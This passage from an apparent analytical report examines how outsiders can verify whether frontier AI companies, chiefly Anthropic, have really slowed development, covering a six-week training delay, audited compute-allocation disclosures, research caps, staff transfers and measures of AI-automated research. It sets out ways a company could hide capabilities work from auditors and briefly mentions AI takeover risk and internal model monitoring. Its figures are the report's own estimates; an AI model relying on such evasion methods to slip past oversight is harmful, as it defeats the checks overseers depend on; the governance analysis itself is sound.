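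A commenter on StanislavKrym's post raised the possibility that Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would now spend its time and compute on post-training them, as part of a natural cycle. Another commenter replied that if Anthropic were using the announcement as cover for racing ahead, someone inside would blow the whistle. This is a reasonable argument against the company having invented a delay, but a weaker one against it having described a real delay favourably. Employees would know that the run had moved, but few may know exactly why.

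Anthropic's security work is hard to classify for the same reason. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Anthropic held back if it could have trained the model on an ordinary cluster in November and chose to wait for a safer one, but the run was simply late if the company had always intended to use the restricted cluster and the work overran.

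Suppose that a company that is still racing has a 50% chance of its large run slipping by six weeks for ordinary reasons, and that it presents half of such slips as restraint. It then announces a voluntary delay with probability 0.25. If a company that had really chosen to wait would announce it with probability 0.9, the likelihood ratio is 3.6, which raises an initial 25% estimate that the company chose to wait to about 55%. That is much higher than the estimate from the bare announcement in the earlier example, but still below the two-thirds needed there.

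If the company must also show an auditor that its chips, power and methods were ready on the original date, a racing company might succeed with probability 0.1, and one that had really waited with probability 0.9. The likelihood ratio would then rise to 9, and the estimated probability that the company really waited would rise to 75%. These figures only concern whether the company chose to delay the run, and a company that did may still make up much of the lost time.

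### How much of a delay remains

The net delay is:

net delay = announced delay × (1 − share recovered)

Anthropic's six-week pause would set it back four weeks if smaller-scale research made up a third of the lost time, or two weeks if it made up two thirds. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei, in a footnote to his essay, concedes that this research will offset some of the delay but by no means all of it. A rival needs a more precise estimate to work out the net delay.

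The growth rates used earlier for illustration, with methods improving threefold a year and training compute growing fivefold, can give a rough estimate. Suppose the original run would have taken 100 days. During a six-week delay, methods improve by about 14%, so the postponed run can reach the same capability in 88 days. If the company also adds chips during the delay, effective compute grows by about 37% and the run takes 73 days.

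| What improves during the six weeks | Length of the run | Share recovered | Net delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 days | 0% | 42 days |
| Methods | 88 days | 28% | 30 days |
| Methods and chips | 73 days | 64% | 15 days |

On these assumptions, a company that stops only the large run can therefore recover between a quarter and two thirds of the time. It recovers less if it also moves researchers to safety work, as Anthropic has, because its methods then improve more slowly and the software overhang is smaller. It also recovers less if the run is shorter, since the same improvement saves only half as many days on a 50-day run.

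The calculation leaves out two effects that work in opposite directions. A company can make up more time after pretraining by shortening RL or testing, which would be a poor outcome if the delay was meant to improve safety. But a model that arrives later also starts helping with research later, so part of the lost time carries over to the next model.

### Whether six weeks is long

Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because the leading US companies are so close to one another, and Chinese models seldom trail them by more than six to twelve months. If Anthropic led its nearest rival by three months, a six-week delay would use up nearly half of that lead. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News. At that pace, a six-week delay loses about as much progress as a twelve-week delay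 would have in 2025.

Any time Anthropic makes up reduces these figures. With a net delay of four weeks, it would lose slightly less than a third of a three-month lead, and with two weeks, less than a sixth. The loss also depends on what its rivals do. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post thought that OpenAI's own safety problems in the autumn had forced it to slow down by about the same amount. If so, Anthropic loses little ground to OpenAI but still loses ground to Google.

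Tech Trenches compares the six-week delay with an earlier one. In October, Amodei wrote on X that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a lead of several months. Anthropic disclosed that earlier delay in a social media post long afterwards, whereas the six-week delay was the subject of a major essay eleven days after the company's shares began trading. Tech Trenches also notes that the six-week delay affected a training run that outsiders could not see, while revenue-earning products arrived on schedule.

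Anthropic's share price on the day of the announcement doesn't show what investors thought of the delay. The shares closed 15.9% higher, according to ABC News, but Tech Trenches concedes that funds had to buy the stock that day because the index provider MSCI was adding it to its global indexes.

Both sides could be right, because they are comparing the delay with different things. Six weeks is a lot to give up in a race where the leaders are a few months apart, but little compared with the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. For a rival, the delay is better evidence that Anthropic will accept some competitive disadvantage than that dangerous capabilities will arrive much later.

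### Releases in October and November 2026

Release dates are the part of a schedule that anyone can check. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Google's claim that the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches. OpenAI did not go ahead with the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

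These release dates mostly reflect decisions the companies made months earlier. OpenAI had resumed training on 1 October and Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model, but a reader who judged by the dates would conclude that OpenAI had slowed down, Anthropic was carrying on as before and Google was speeding up. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it about seven months later, in March 2023. If a company started a 100-day pretraining run in mid-November 2026 and then took as long as OpenAI did with GPT-4, it would release the model in late September 2027. A six-week delay would move the release to November 2027.

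The releases of autumn 2026 can't confirm or refute a delay that began in November, even if companies are quicker now. Anthropic kept shipping products, as Tech Trenches says, but it would have done so whether or not the delay was real. When the postponed model comes out, outsiders will struggle to separate six weeks of deliberate waiting from everything else that affected the release date.

A developer that waits while Google releases four models in about a month is taking a real commercial risk, which makes the delay somewhat more credible as a sacrifice. Google's releases also show that a delay at one company is poor evidence about the industry as a whole.

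### What a useful schedule would contain

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) after the summer pauses that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". A developer could partly meet this need by registering each large training run before it starts.

The planned start date is the most important entry because it supplies the missing baseline. A company that doesn't want competitors to see its plans could file the date with an auditor or a regulator, who would publish it when the date passed or when the company claimed credit for a delay. The company could still cheat by registering dates it knows to be too early. To make this harder, it should register all its large runs, including those it doesn't intend to delay. If its last five runs all began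 about five weeks late, a six-week delay to the next one would be little evidence that it had slowed down.

The entry also needs the run's size in FLOP and its expected length. Otherwise a company could postpone a modest run and start a larger one under another name. The entry should cover large RL runs as well as pretraining, since OpenAI mainly paused RL in 2026.

The company should then report the actual start, and any stop or restart, within a few days. OpenAI's pause in September would have been much more informative if the restart had become public on 2 October. Such a report need not reveal anything about the company's methods, and an auditor could check it against the cluster's job records.

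Stop and restart conditions are harder to write. A stop condition would name the events or test results that halt a run, and a restart condition would specify what the company must fix and who decides whether it has. Anthropic will start in January if it is satisfied with its own progress, so a rival has to guess both the standard and the date. OpenAI gave more detail about the flaws it had repaired in September, but only after training had resumed. If a company published its conditions beforehand and let an outside evaluator decide whether it had met them, it could not end a pause simply because a competitor had released a better model.

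A postponed run also leaves thousands of chips free for other work. The company could use them for safety research or to serve customers, but it could also use them for experiments to improve the postponed model. The register would therefore have to include how the company used the chips during the delay.

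## How a company divides its computing power

UA.News reports that Anthropic is using its delay to reallocate people and resources. How much the delay slows the company depends on what it does with the chips meant for the postponed run, and an outsider would need a figure covering all its chips to judge that.

Experiments, data generation, training runs and the company's own AI agents all use the same chips, and the final training run of a new model takes a small part of the total. The blogger felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, puts that run at about 10% of a company's R&D compute, though this figure comes mainly from an estimate for one company in one year. If R&D took 64% of a company's chips, the final run would take about 6%, and the company could halve the compute for that run by moving 3% of its chips to other work.

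AI agents are a newer use of computing power. OpenAI reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday on the same day in September 2026 that its chief scientist called for an industry slowdown (Constantin, 2026, *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*). A complete account of how the company uses its chips would include those that run its agents.

Computing power is also scarce enough that researchers fight over it. Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* reports that Noam Shazeer's return to Google in 2024 cost the company $2.7 billion. Less than two years later, Google cut the computing power of one of his teams in favour of another project, and he soon left for OpenAI. A company that takes chips away from capabilities research therefore risks losing researchers as well as time, even if it makes the cut only for show.

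A company's split of computing power measures only what goes into research. A team that finds better methods or has better agents can make more progress with the same chips.

### Verified disclosures, step by step

In November 2026, Lifland proposed that companies publish verified compute allocation disclosures (VCAD), which are regular, externally audited reports of how they use their computing power. A week later, Larsen and Dean described how a company could produce one.

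The company begins by logging every job on its chips. Each entry records the type of chip, the time window, the chip-hours and who started the job. For research jobs, the log also records the code and datasets, any AI agent that launched the job, and any jobs or agents that the job launched in turn. For inference (running a finished model), it records the model, the amount of text processed and whether the results feed into training. The company also keeps transcripts, unless it has promised a customer not to retain data.

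It then converts the chip-hours to a common unit, such as hours on an Nvidia H100. The conversion ratio affects each use's share of the total. If a company spends 1,000 hours of a newer chip on research and 1,000 hours of an H100 on customers, research accounts for 71% of the total when the newer chip counts as 2.5 H100s, but 67% when it counts as two. Larsen and Dean want companies to publish the ratios they use.

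Next, AI classifiers and human reviewers sort the jobs into capabilities and non-capabilities work. The company also estimates how much of its fleet is idle, including spare chips, downtime and new racks not yet in use.

Every two weeks, the company publishes a report with the resulting percentages, its method and an estimated error rate. The report also includes short descriptions of about 30 non-capabilities projects, which the company picks at random in proportion to the compute they used. A third-party auditor verifies the report, and the company includes any discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve.

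Larsen and Dean give two example disclosures, one for a company that is not pacing and one for a company that is:

| Use of the fleet | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguard classifiers, which check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Non-capabilities R&D | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The columns add up to 98% and 99%. The remainder is apparently customer work that the company later trains on. Larsen and Dean count such work towards capabilities, so their totals for capabilities are 66% and 20%.

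Lifland considers public disclosure desirable but less necessary than verification. That may be right for a government that enforces a limit and can read the auditor's findings, but a rival company can't see them and depends on what is published.

The two-week interval is useful to a rival because a company could move chips from customers back to research very quickly, whereas building a data centre takes years. In the example, going from 20% back to 66% would more than triple the computing power for capabilities work.

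### Whether a 15% cap buys a year

Larsen and Dean's rough estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year depends on how much research slows when it loses chips. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* reports the AI Futures Project's view that a tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the same relation holds for smaller changes, the slowdown from a cut in research share is:

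slowdown = (old share / new share)^0.7

The exponent is 0.7 because 10^0.7 is about 5. A cut from 64% to 15% is a factor of 4.3, which slows progress by a factor of about 2.8. Progress that would have taken seven months then takes about 19, so the cap causes a delay of roughly a year.

The result is sensitive to both numbers. If a tenfold increase in compute brought only a threefold speed-up, the cap would stretch the explosion from seven months to 14, a delay of seven months instead of 12. If the explosion would have lasted a year and a half without restraint, a length the AI Futures Project has used as an example, the original relation gives a delay of more than two and a half years. Growth of the fleet, which the calculation ignores, shortens all these delays.

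Some independent evidence suggests that compute matters this much. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the growth of AI time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that an AI model completes at a stated success rate. In the paper's model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, models trained with more compute had longer time horizons, and the relation was roughly linear on logarithmic scales and the same for both families. But this test covers the compute used to train finished models. It doesn't measure how much more slowly researchers find new methods when they have fewer chips for experiments, which Larsen and Dean's proposal depends on.

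ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that US companies could accept such a cut because returns from compute diminish. Each further step in capability takes a multiple of the compute of the last one, so a company that gives up a large share of its chips loses less ground than one might expect, especially to Chinese companies that are short of chips themselves. The same argument implies that the cut would delay AI progress less. Advocates need to assume the same rate of diminishing returns when they estimate the ground lost under the cap and the delay it would produce.

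The estimate also assumes that the cap works from the start. Larsen and Dean published their proposal about six weeks before January 2027, which would leave companies very little time to build the logs and agree on definitions. A cap at one company wouldn't delay the intelligence explosion by a year if its competitors carried on. Larsen and Dean say they published quickly and aren't very confident in any given detail. Even if the cap does cause a year's delay, they think this would most likely be too little to prevent AI systems from taking over, so governments should use the year to put something more durable in place.

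### What counts as capabilities research

Larsen and Dean define capabilities R&D broadly, as any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. This includes experiments on algorithms and data, data generation and filtering, training more capable models, and any internal use of AI for these purposes. They concede that a precise definition is hard to give, but argue that the exact boundary matters little as long as a company can't gain much capability from work that falls outside it.

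A company's computing power is hard to divide by purpose because the same work can serve more than one. A company might study how to run its models more cheaply to serve more customers, but the same improvement lets it run more research agents on the same chips. Staff who measure a model's dangerous skills for safety reasons also find out where it is weak. Synthetic data can also serve different purposes, and the company may not have chosen one when it generates the data.

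Under felipecalerof's definition, compute counts as R&D if the company controls it and the outputs benefit R&D in some way. This includes compute bought through an API, a paid connection to another firm's model, so a company's use of a competitor's model for its own research would count. It is unclear whether internal use for finance or other office work counts.

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project suggested that companies spend at least 70% of their compute on outside customers and at least 25% on safety research whose code and results they must publish, which would leave at most 5% for capabilities. This was meant to let an auditor check that a company had published its safety work without having to decide whether the work was really about safety. If a company used its safety compute to improve its models, all its competitors could read the research.

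Safety researchers want to work on the company's latest models, but publishing their research could reveal how the company built them, which it won't want. The AI Futures Project would allow some redactions, such as code that reveals a model's architecture, and would start with a safety share of only 5% while it adjusted the rules. In its modelling, it assumed that even with transparency, the safety research would improve capabilities as much as spending another 5% of the fleet on capabilities R&D. On that assumption, half of the compute that effectively goes to capabilities would be correctly labelled as safety research.

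A rival can learn more from changes in a company's figures than from their level, provided the company defines them the same way each time. If the definition changes, the company should recalculate the earlier figures under the new one.

### Misclassified work and missing chips

Lifland distinguishes two things an auditor must verify: that the chips the auditor can see do what the company claims, and that the company has no other chips.

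Larsen and Dean's random sample helps with visible chips. If f is the fraction of non-capabilities compute that a company has labelled wrongly, the chance that a sample of 30 projects contains at least one of the wrongly labelled ones is:

1 − (1 − f)^30

If 5% of the compute is mislabelled, the chance of picking out a mislabelled project is 79% in a single report and approaches certainty after a few. If 1% is mislabelled, the chance in a single report is 26%. Someone must still recognise that the project is capabilities research, which a company can describe as safety research, and its researchers may sincerely believe that description.

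The same mistake matters more at a company that has slowed. In the example without pacing, mislabelling a quarter of the non-capabilities R&D would hide 1% of the fleet, which is trivial next to 64%. In the example with pacing, it would hide almost 3%, so the company would be doing about 14% more capabilities research than it reported.

Compute outside the audit can have a larger effect. Suppose a company reports using 20% of its audited chips for capabilities R&D, but secretly uses additional chips equal to 10% of the audited fleet, all for the same research. It is then doing 50% more capabilities research than it reports. It could rent the hidden chips through another firm. Anthropic's prospectus lists eight partners that supply or lease it chips or computing capacity, so even an honest inventory would take some work.

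Larsen and Dean accept that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a cap would give companies strong reasons to evade it. They argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6% even under a cap. That figure is a projection for a system that was still a proposal when they wrote, and it can hold only if auditors find nearly all the chips and agree on what counts as capabilities research.

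The effect of the 6% error also depends on whether it is 6% of the reported figure or 6% of the fleet. If it is 6% of the reported figure, a company that reported 15% would really be at 16% or less. If it is 6% of the fleet, the same company could be at 21%, with 40% more capabilities research than the cap allows. In the seven-month example, that would reduce the delay from about 12 months to about eight. An error of that size would also completely hide a shift of five percentage points from capabilities to safety.

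### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's prospectus is the closest a frontier developer has come to disclosing how it divides its computing power. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion to serve paying customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access to Claude cost at most another $640 million. That leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models.

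Estimated spending on training, research and internal use was $1.20 billion in the first half of 2025, out of a total of $2.33 billion. Over the following year it rose about fivefold, and its share of the total rose from about half to two thirds. Two thirds is close to the share in Larsen and Dean's example of a company that isn't pacing.

The figures end in June, before Anthropic's pauses, so they can't show whether it has slowed since. They are more useful as a baseline for its later accounts. But the estimate combines safety research, capabilities research and routine office use in one total, and Anthropic doesn't disclose how it decides the split. It describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads".

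The accounts are also in dollars, and the price of computing changes. The price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose by 60% in a year, according to figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis reported by Hindustan Times. If Anthropic had paid 60% more for every chip-hour in 2026, its fivefold increase in research spending would have bought only about three times as many chip-hours. The real increase in computing could be larger, because Anthropic probably paid less than that on older contracts and newer chips do more work in an hour.

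Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD but doesn't say how much of each. It buys most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and records the expense when the capacity becomes available, whether or not the chips are in use. When demand exceeds this capacity, it buys short-term compute at a higher unit price. If it uses the short-term compute mainly for customers, they account for a larger share of spending than of chip-hours.

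A company's reported research spending could fall because it negotiated a better price for computing, or rise while it used fewer chips. felipecalerof also objects to counting chip-hours, and would instead count the floating-point operations (FLOP) a company performs across all its R&D, including failed runs. If a team raised the utilisation of its chips from 30% to 50%, it would do two thirds more computation in the same number of chip-hours, and only a count of FLOP would include the increase.

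### A smaller share of a larger fleet

Even a correct percentage can mislead, because frontier companies are adding chips so quickly. If a company cuts the share that goes to capabilities R&D, the growth of its fleet will eventually bring the absolute amount back to where it was. The time this takes, in years, is:

t = ln(old share / new share) / ln(g)

If the fleet grows by a factor of g = 2.5 each year, a cut from 64% to 20% gives t = ln(3.2) / ln(2.5) ≈ 1.27 years, or about 15 months.

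Epoch AI estimates in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* that OpenAI's stock of compute was growing about 2.2-fold a year in 2025, and expects growth to slow as projects get larger. Tangermann's *OpenAI’s Latest Thing It’s Bragging About Is Actually Kind of Sad* describes an OpenAI memo that puts Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts in 2025 and at seven to eight gigawatts by the end of 2027. Over two years, that is growth of 2.2- to 2.4-fold a year in electrical power, and computing power would grow faster because newer chips do more per watt. Bug's *Globalni kapacitet AI-ja udvostručuje se svakih sedam mjeseci* reports that the total capacity of AI chips from all the main designers has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

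| Cut in capabilities share | Fleet grows 2.2-fold a year | 2.5-fold | 3.3-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64% to 59% | 1.2 months | 1.1 months | 0.8 months |
| 64% to 54% | 2.6 months | 2.2 months | 1.7 months |
| 64% to 20% | 18 months | 15 months | 12 months |
| 64% to 15% | 22 months | 19 months | 15 months |

When a company announces that it has moved 5 to 10% of its computing power from capabilities to safety work, typical fleet growth would replace that amount in one to two months. The safety research may be valuable, but the announcement is almost no evidence that capabilities research will be smaller a few months later.

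OpenAI's monitoring uses compute on a similar scale. In August 2026 the company said its new safety monitoring added about 20% to compute use (Constantin, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, 2026). It now monitors its frontier models in most internal and external settings (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). If the 20% applied to all its research and it had no spare chips, OpenAI could do about 17% less research with the same chips. Growth of 2.5-fold a year would make up for that in less than two and a half months. OpenAI would want the monitoring even if it were racing, since another attack like the one on Hugging Face could stop its training again.

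A cut in research's share of computing power still has an effect after the company's total has grown enough to bring research compute back to its old level. A company that cut the share from 64% to 20% has less than a third of the research compute it would have had at the old share, so it is slower than it could have been, even if it is no slower than before.

A company can spend a much smaller share of its compute budget on research without cutting the amount. Tom's Hardware reports that one of Anthropic's contracts, with SpaceXAI, will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. Six months at that rate would cost $18.6 billion, twice Anthropic's entire compute bill for the first half of the year. If Anthropic used all of this capacity for customers and changed nothing else, the share of its compute spending on training, research and internal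 use would fall from 66% to about 22%, although the amount of computing power for those uses would stay the same.

A company would have good commercial reasons to shift computing power from research to serving customers. Anthropic says that customer demand exceeds its available computing power, and in the first half of 2026 it earned almost seven dollars for every dollar it spent on serving paying customers. That revenue can buy more chips, some of which may later go to research. A company may therefore still be racing even if the share of its computing power used for research falls.

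Suppose a rival that had slowed would report a large fall in research's share of its compute with probability 0.9, and a racing rival with fast-growing sales would do so with probability 0.3. The likelihood ratio is 3, which raises the estimated probability that the rival has slowed from 25% to 50%. The probabilities of reporting both this fall and a fall in total research compute might be 0.6 and 0.05. The first is only 0.6 because many companies that had slowed would not reduce their total research compute. The ratio for the two falls together is 12, which raises the estimate from 25% to 80%.

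Companies should publish both the share of their computing power that goes to research and the absolute amount. If they want to hide the size of their fleets, they could publish research compute as an index, with a fixed starting month set to 100. If research started at 64% of the fleet, an index of 250 a year later with the same share would mean that research compute had grown as fast as the fleet. An index of 100 with a share of 26% would mean that all the new chips had gone to other uses.

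A company that lowers the share of its compute used for research can later move the other chips back. Forethought raises this objection to a related plan from the AI Futures Project, in which the United States and China would pause software progress from about 2030 but continue to build up compute. Forethought calculates that compute would have grown a hundredfold by 2033, so an intelligence explosion would be 25 times as fast if the deal then broke down. A company that holds its research share down while its fleet grows creates the same danger on a smaller scale. If its total compute grew 2.5-fold a year for two years while its research share stayed at 20%, it could then return the share to 64% and have more than six times as much research compute as when it began, in addition to any software overhang.

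### Caps, taxes and thresholds

A limit on the absolute amount of R&D compute would avoid the growth problem. felipecalerof proposes a hard cap on the total a company may use in a year, a progressive tax on use just below the cap, and a separate cap on the size of any single training run. The cap on single runs is a backstop in case a company uses its whole allowance on one very large model or disguises research as customer service, which is harder to do with one large run than with thousands of experiments.

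The cap fixes the amount of research compute, at an uncertain cost to the company. The tax instead sets a price, so the most valuable research continues, but the amount of compute used is uncertain. As AI becomes more profitable, companies will be willing to pay more tax, so the tax will slow research less over time. This eases some of the pressure that builds under a fixed cap, but it also means that a company could pay more tax and do more research each year.

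If governments published the payments, rivals could use them to roughly estimate a company's research compute, and the company could not inflate that figure without paying more. But under either rule, a company would want to understate its R&D compute, and it could split itself into several entities to get a larger allowance. Company-level caps limit only the leading companies, so followers can catch up, and companies still learn from one another's published research.

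felipecalerof would raise a company's cap if it could show regulators that it was able to manage faster progress safely. A rival that saw research compute rise would then have to know whether the company had broken the limit or earned a higher one.

IFP, a US think tank, proposes making reallocation depend on evidence of danger. The first step would be to specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. Once a company exceeded a threshold, it would have incentives to move compute and staff from those activities to safety research, or to serving customers and developing new applications. Larsen and Dean's cap applies from a fixed date whatever the models can do, whereas IFP's scheme might require no reallocation for years.

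IFP's approach avoids slowing research that turns out to be harmless, but it also makes the compute split harder for a rival to interpret. A company below the thresholds could devote 64% of its fleet to capabilities R&D and comply fully. A company above them would have to move resources only out of the activities that IFP considers most dangerous. IFP says that AI capabilities might still improve much faster under such pacing than they do now. To recognise this kind of restraint, a rival would need a breakdown by research activity, which is far more detailed than the five categories in Larsen and Dean's example and closer to what companies most want to keep secret.

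## Staff transfers and limits on internal use of new models

IFP proposes that companies move both staff and computing power away from dangerous research. Anthropic has started to move staff and has also restricted what its newest models may work on. A rival has to check both the transfers and the restrictions, because a company can move researchers to safety work and let AI agents take over their previous work, which would wrongly look like a slowdown to anyone counting only staff.

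### People and agents

If agents can do research by themselves, a rough count of a company's research labour is:

L = H + q × M

A company's research labour is L = H + qM, where H is the number of workdays people put into capabilities research, M is the number of agent-workdays, and q is the value of an agent-workday as a fraction of a human one. Suppose 1,000 people work on capabilities, there are 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday, as OpenAI reported, and an agent-workday is worth a fifth of a human one. Then L is 1,000 + 0.2 × 3,100 = 1,620 per workday. If the company moves 100 of these people to safety work, it loses about 6% of its research labour. It can make up the loss by using about 16% more agents or by making each agent-workday worth about 16% more.

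But agents may be of little use without people to direct them. At Anthropic, AI speeds up research mostly by assisting people, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Labour is then closer to:

L = H × s

where s is the factor by which AI speeds up each person. Moving 10% of the researchers now costs 10% of the labour, and s has to rise by 11% to replace them. On either formula, a modest improvement in the company's models cancels the transfer of a tenth of its researchers.

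Both formulas leave out chips and talent. Researchers compete for computing power, so those who stay each get more of it, and research slows by less than the drop in headcount suggests. But a few people may matter far more than the rest. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi describes how Anthropic gave the evaluator METR its headcount and its records of which staff had contributed to which advances. A rival would learn more from those records than from the number of people who moved.

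### Anthropic's transfers

Anthropic began its 2026 transfers in August with about 150 product engineers. Mathur reports that it has since moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from its RL, pretraining and inference teams, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical team leaders.

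The product engineers' transfer probably slowed products more than research. Moving people out of the RL and pretraining teams is better evidence of a slowdown, because those teams make the models more capable. The team leaders' transfer could matter most, if they led capabilities work and no deputy took over.

The number of staff transferred is hard to interpret without the size of the teams they left. If 140 people left capabilities teams of 500, those teams lost 28% of their staff. If they left teams of 2,000, the loss was 7%, and one or two better models could make up for it.

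The duration of the transfer is missing too. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the six-week delay in pretraining helped Anthropic move people to security work. Some of them may have had less to do while the run was on hold, and may return to their previous work when it starts. In that case, the transfer adds little evidence of a slowdown beyond the delay itself.

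A company can also hire replacements for the staff it transfers. If a capabilities staff of 1,000 loses 140 people and then grows by 5% a month, it is back to about 1,000 in three months. A useful disclosure would therefore give the number of people in capabilities research before the transfer and every month afterwards.

A useful report on staff transfers would also list the projects that stopped, because an engineer could change teams and keep doing much the same work. According to Mathur, Anthropic is strengthening its RL environments and pretraining data to improve alignment. An engineer who built RL environments in the RL team could build them in an alignment team, and a model trained in them might become more capable as well as safer.

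Staffing figures can also fail to show a slowdown if a company reassigns AI agents instead of people. Claude is helping Anthropic replace software from outside suppliers with more secure programs of its own. If a company put half its agents on such work and moved no staff, its capabilities research would slow but its staffing figures would not change.

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI shifted resources towards safety in August. "Resources" can mean people, chips or money, so a rival can't compare this shift with Anthropic's numbers. Staffing figures would be comparable only if Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all counted the same kinds of staff in the same way.

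A company that is still racing also has reasons to announce transfers like Anthropic's, since it needs to protect its models from theft and reassure regulators. If a racing company would announce them with probability 0.5, and a company that had slowed would do so with probability 0.9, the likelihood ratio is 1.8. The announcement would then raise the estimated probability that the company has slowed from an initial 25% to about 38%.

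### Hiring, departures and testimony

Outsiders can estimate some of the staffing figures that a company doesn't publish. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), which proposes ways to track how far AI carries out AI research, suggests that nonprofit research groups estimate the number of researchers at each company from public sources. Job advertisements and professional profiles could be used for this. If a company says it is moving people out of pretraining but still advertises for pretraining researchers, there is reason to question its claim. But many technical staff have job titles that don't reveal their team, and people may update their profiles months late.

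Departures reduce a company's research labour, but the reasons people leave are more informative. At a staff meeting in September 2026, Altman discussed a joint voluntary pause with rival companies. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that by then OpenAI had lost employees and former researchers had published warnings. If someone resigns because a company is moving too fast, that is evidence against the company's claim to have slowed. Resigning also means giving up a job, which makes the protest more credible than a press release. But employees who are content with the pace stay and say nothing, and what a former employee knows goes out of date within months.

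Insiders' accounts have been broadly right at least once. Freedom Bunker reports claims by people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI that both companies have unreleased models far more capable than those on sale. METR, an outside evaluator, had already confirmed that Anthropic had such models. Thezvi argues more broadly that METR's findings should have surprised nobody, because insiders had long been warning that progress was speeding up.

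### How much of the research AI does

Research work done by models is harder to count than work done by staff. In September 2026 Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, which measures the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads under human supervision. The share was below 1% in February and 26% in August. Anthropic's own models rated the work, and they may rate a model's contribution higher than an outside researcher would.

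A share can also rise without AI taking over any work that people did before. Suppose people lead 100 projects in February and the same 100 in August, and Claude leads 35 more that nobody would otherwise have attempted. The index rises from zero to 26%. Research could be much faster or hardly changed, depending on how important those 35 projects are.

Thezvi quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and may come close to full automation by the end of the year. The remaining tasks are probably the hardest, so the trend may not continue that far. A company could also keep the index flat by naming a person as the leader of each project. A flat index would therefore be poor evidence that the company had slowed down.

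Another measure is the share of new code that AI writes. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from single digits before early 2025, according to a summary by Fudan University. Engineers merged about eight times as much code in a quarter as in the same period of 2024. If people wrote a fifth of that, they wrote about 1.6 times as much code as was merged in total in the same period of 2024. Much of Claude's code may therefore have been in addition to what people would have written anyway.

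Fudan University notes that lines of code don't directly measure productivity. They also don't show what the code is for. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and such fixes add to the merged code, as new training methods do. A company that shifted its work from capabilities to security could therefore keep its figure at 80% or raise it.

### The twofold test and METR's review

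Anthropic also assesses whether AI has doubled the speed of its research for a sustained period, which is a more direct measure of results than a share of projects or code. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with a private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that the speedup might plausibly have exceeded two overall.

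METR calculated from the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. The phrase "not yet by a factor of 2" is true of 1.97, but it would also be true of 1.2, and a rival would respond very differently to those two numbers. METR suggested that calling the acceleration roughly two would have told readers more. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* also quotes METR's judgment that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

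In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A rival that relied on the public report would have missed this for about three months.

METR published its own estimate of the acceleration on the same day in November. It had worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's pace in October 2026 was twice its pace from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

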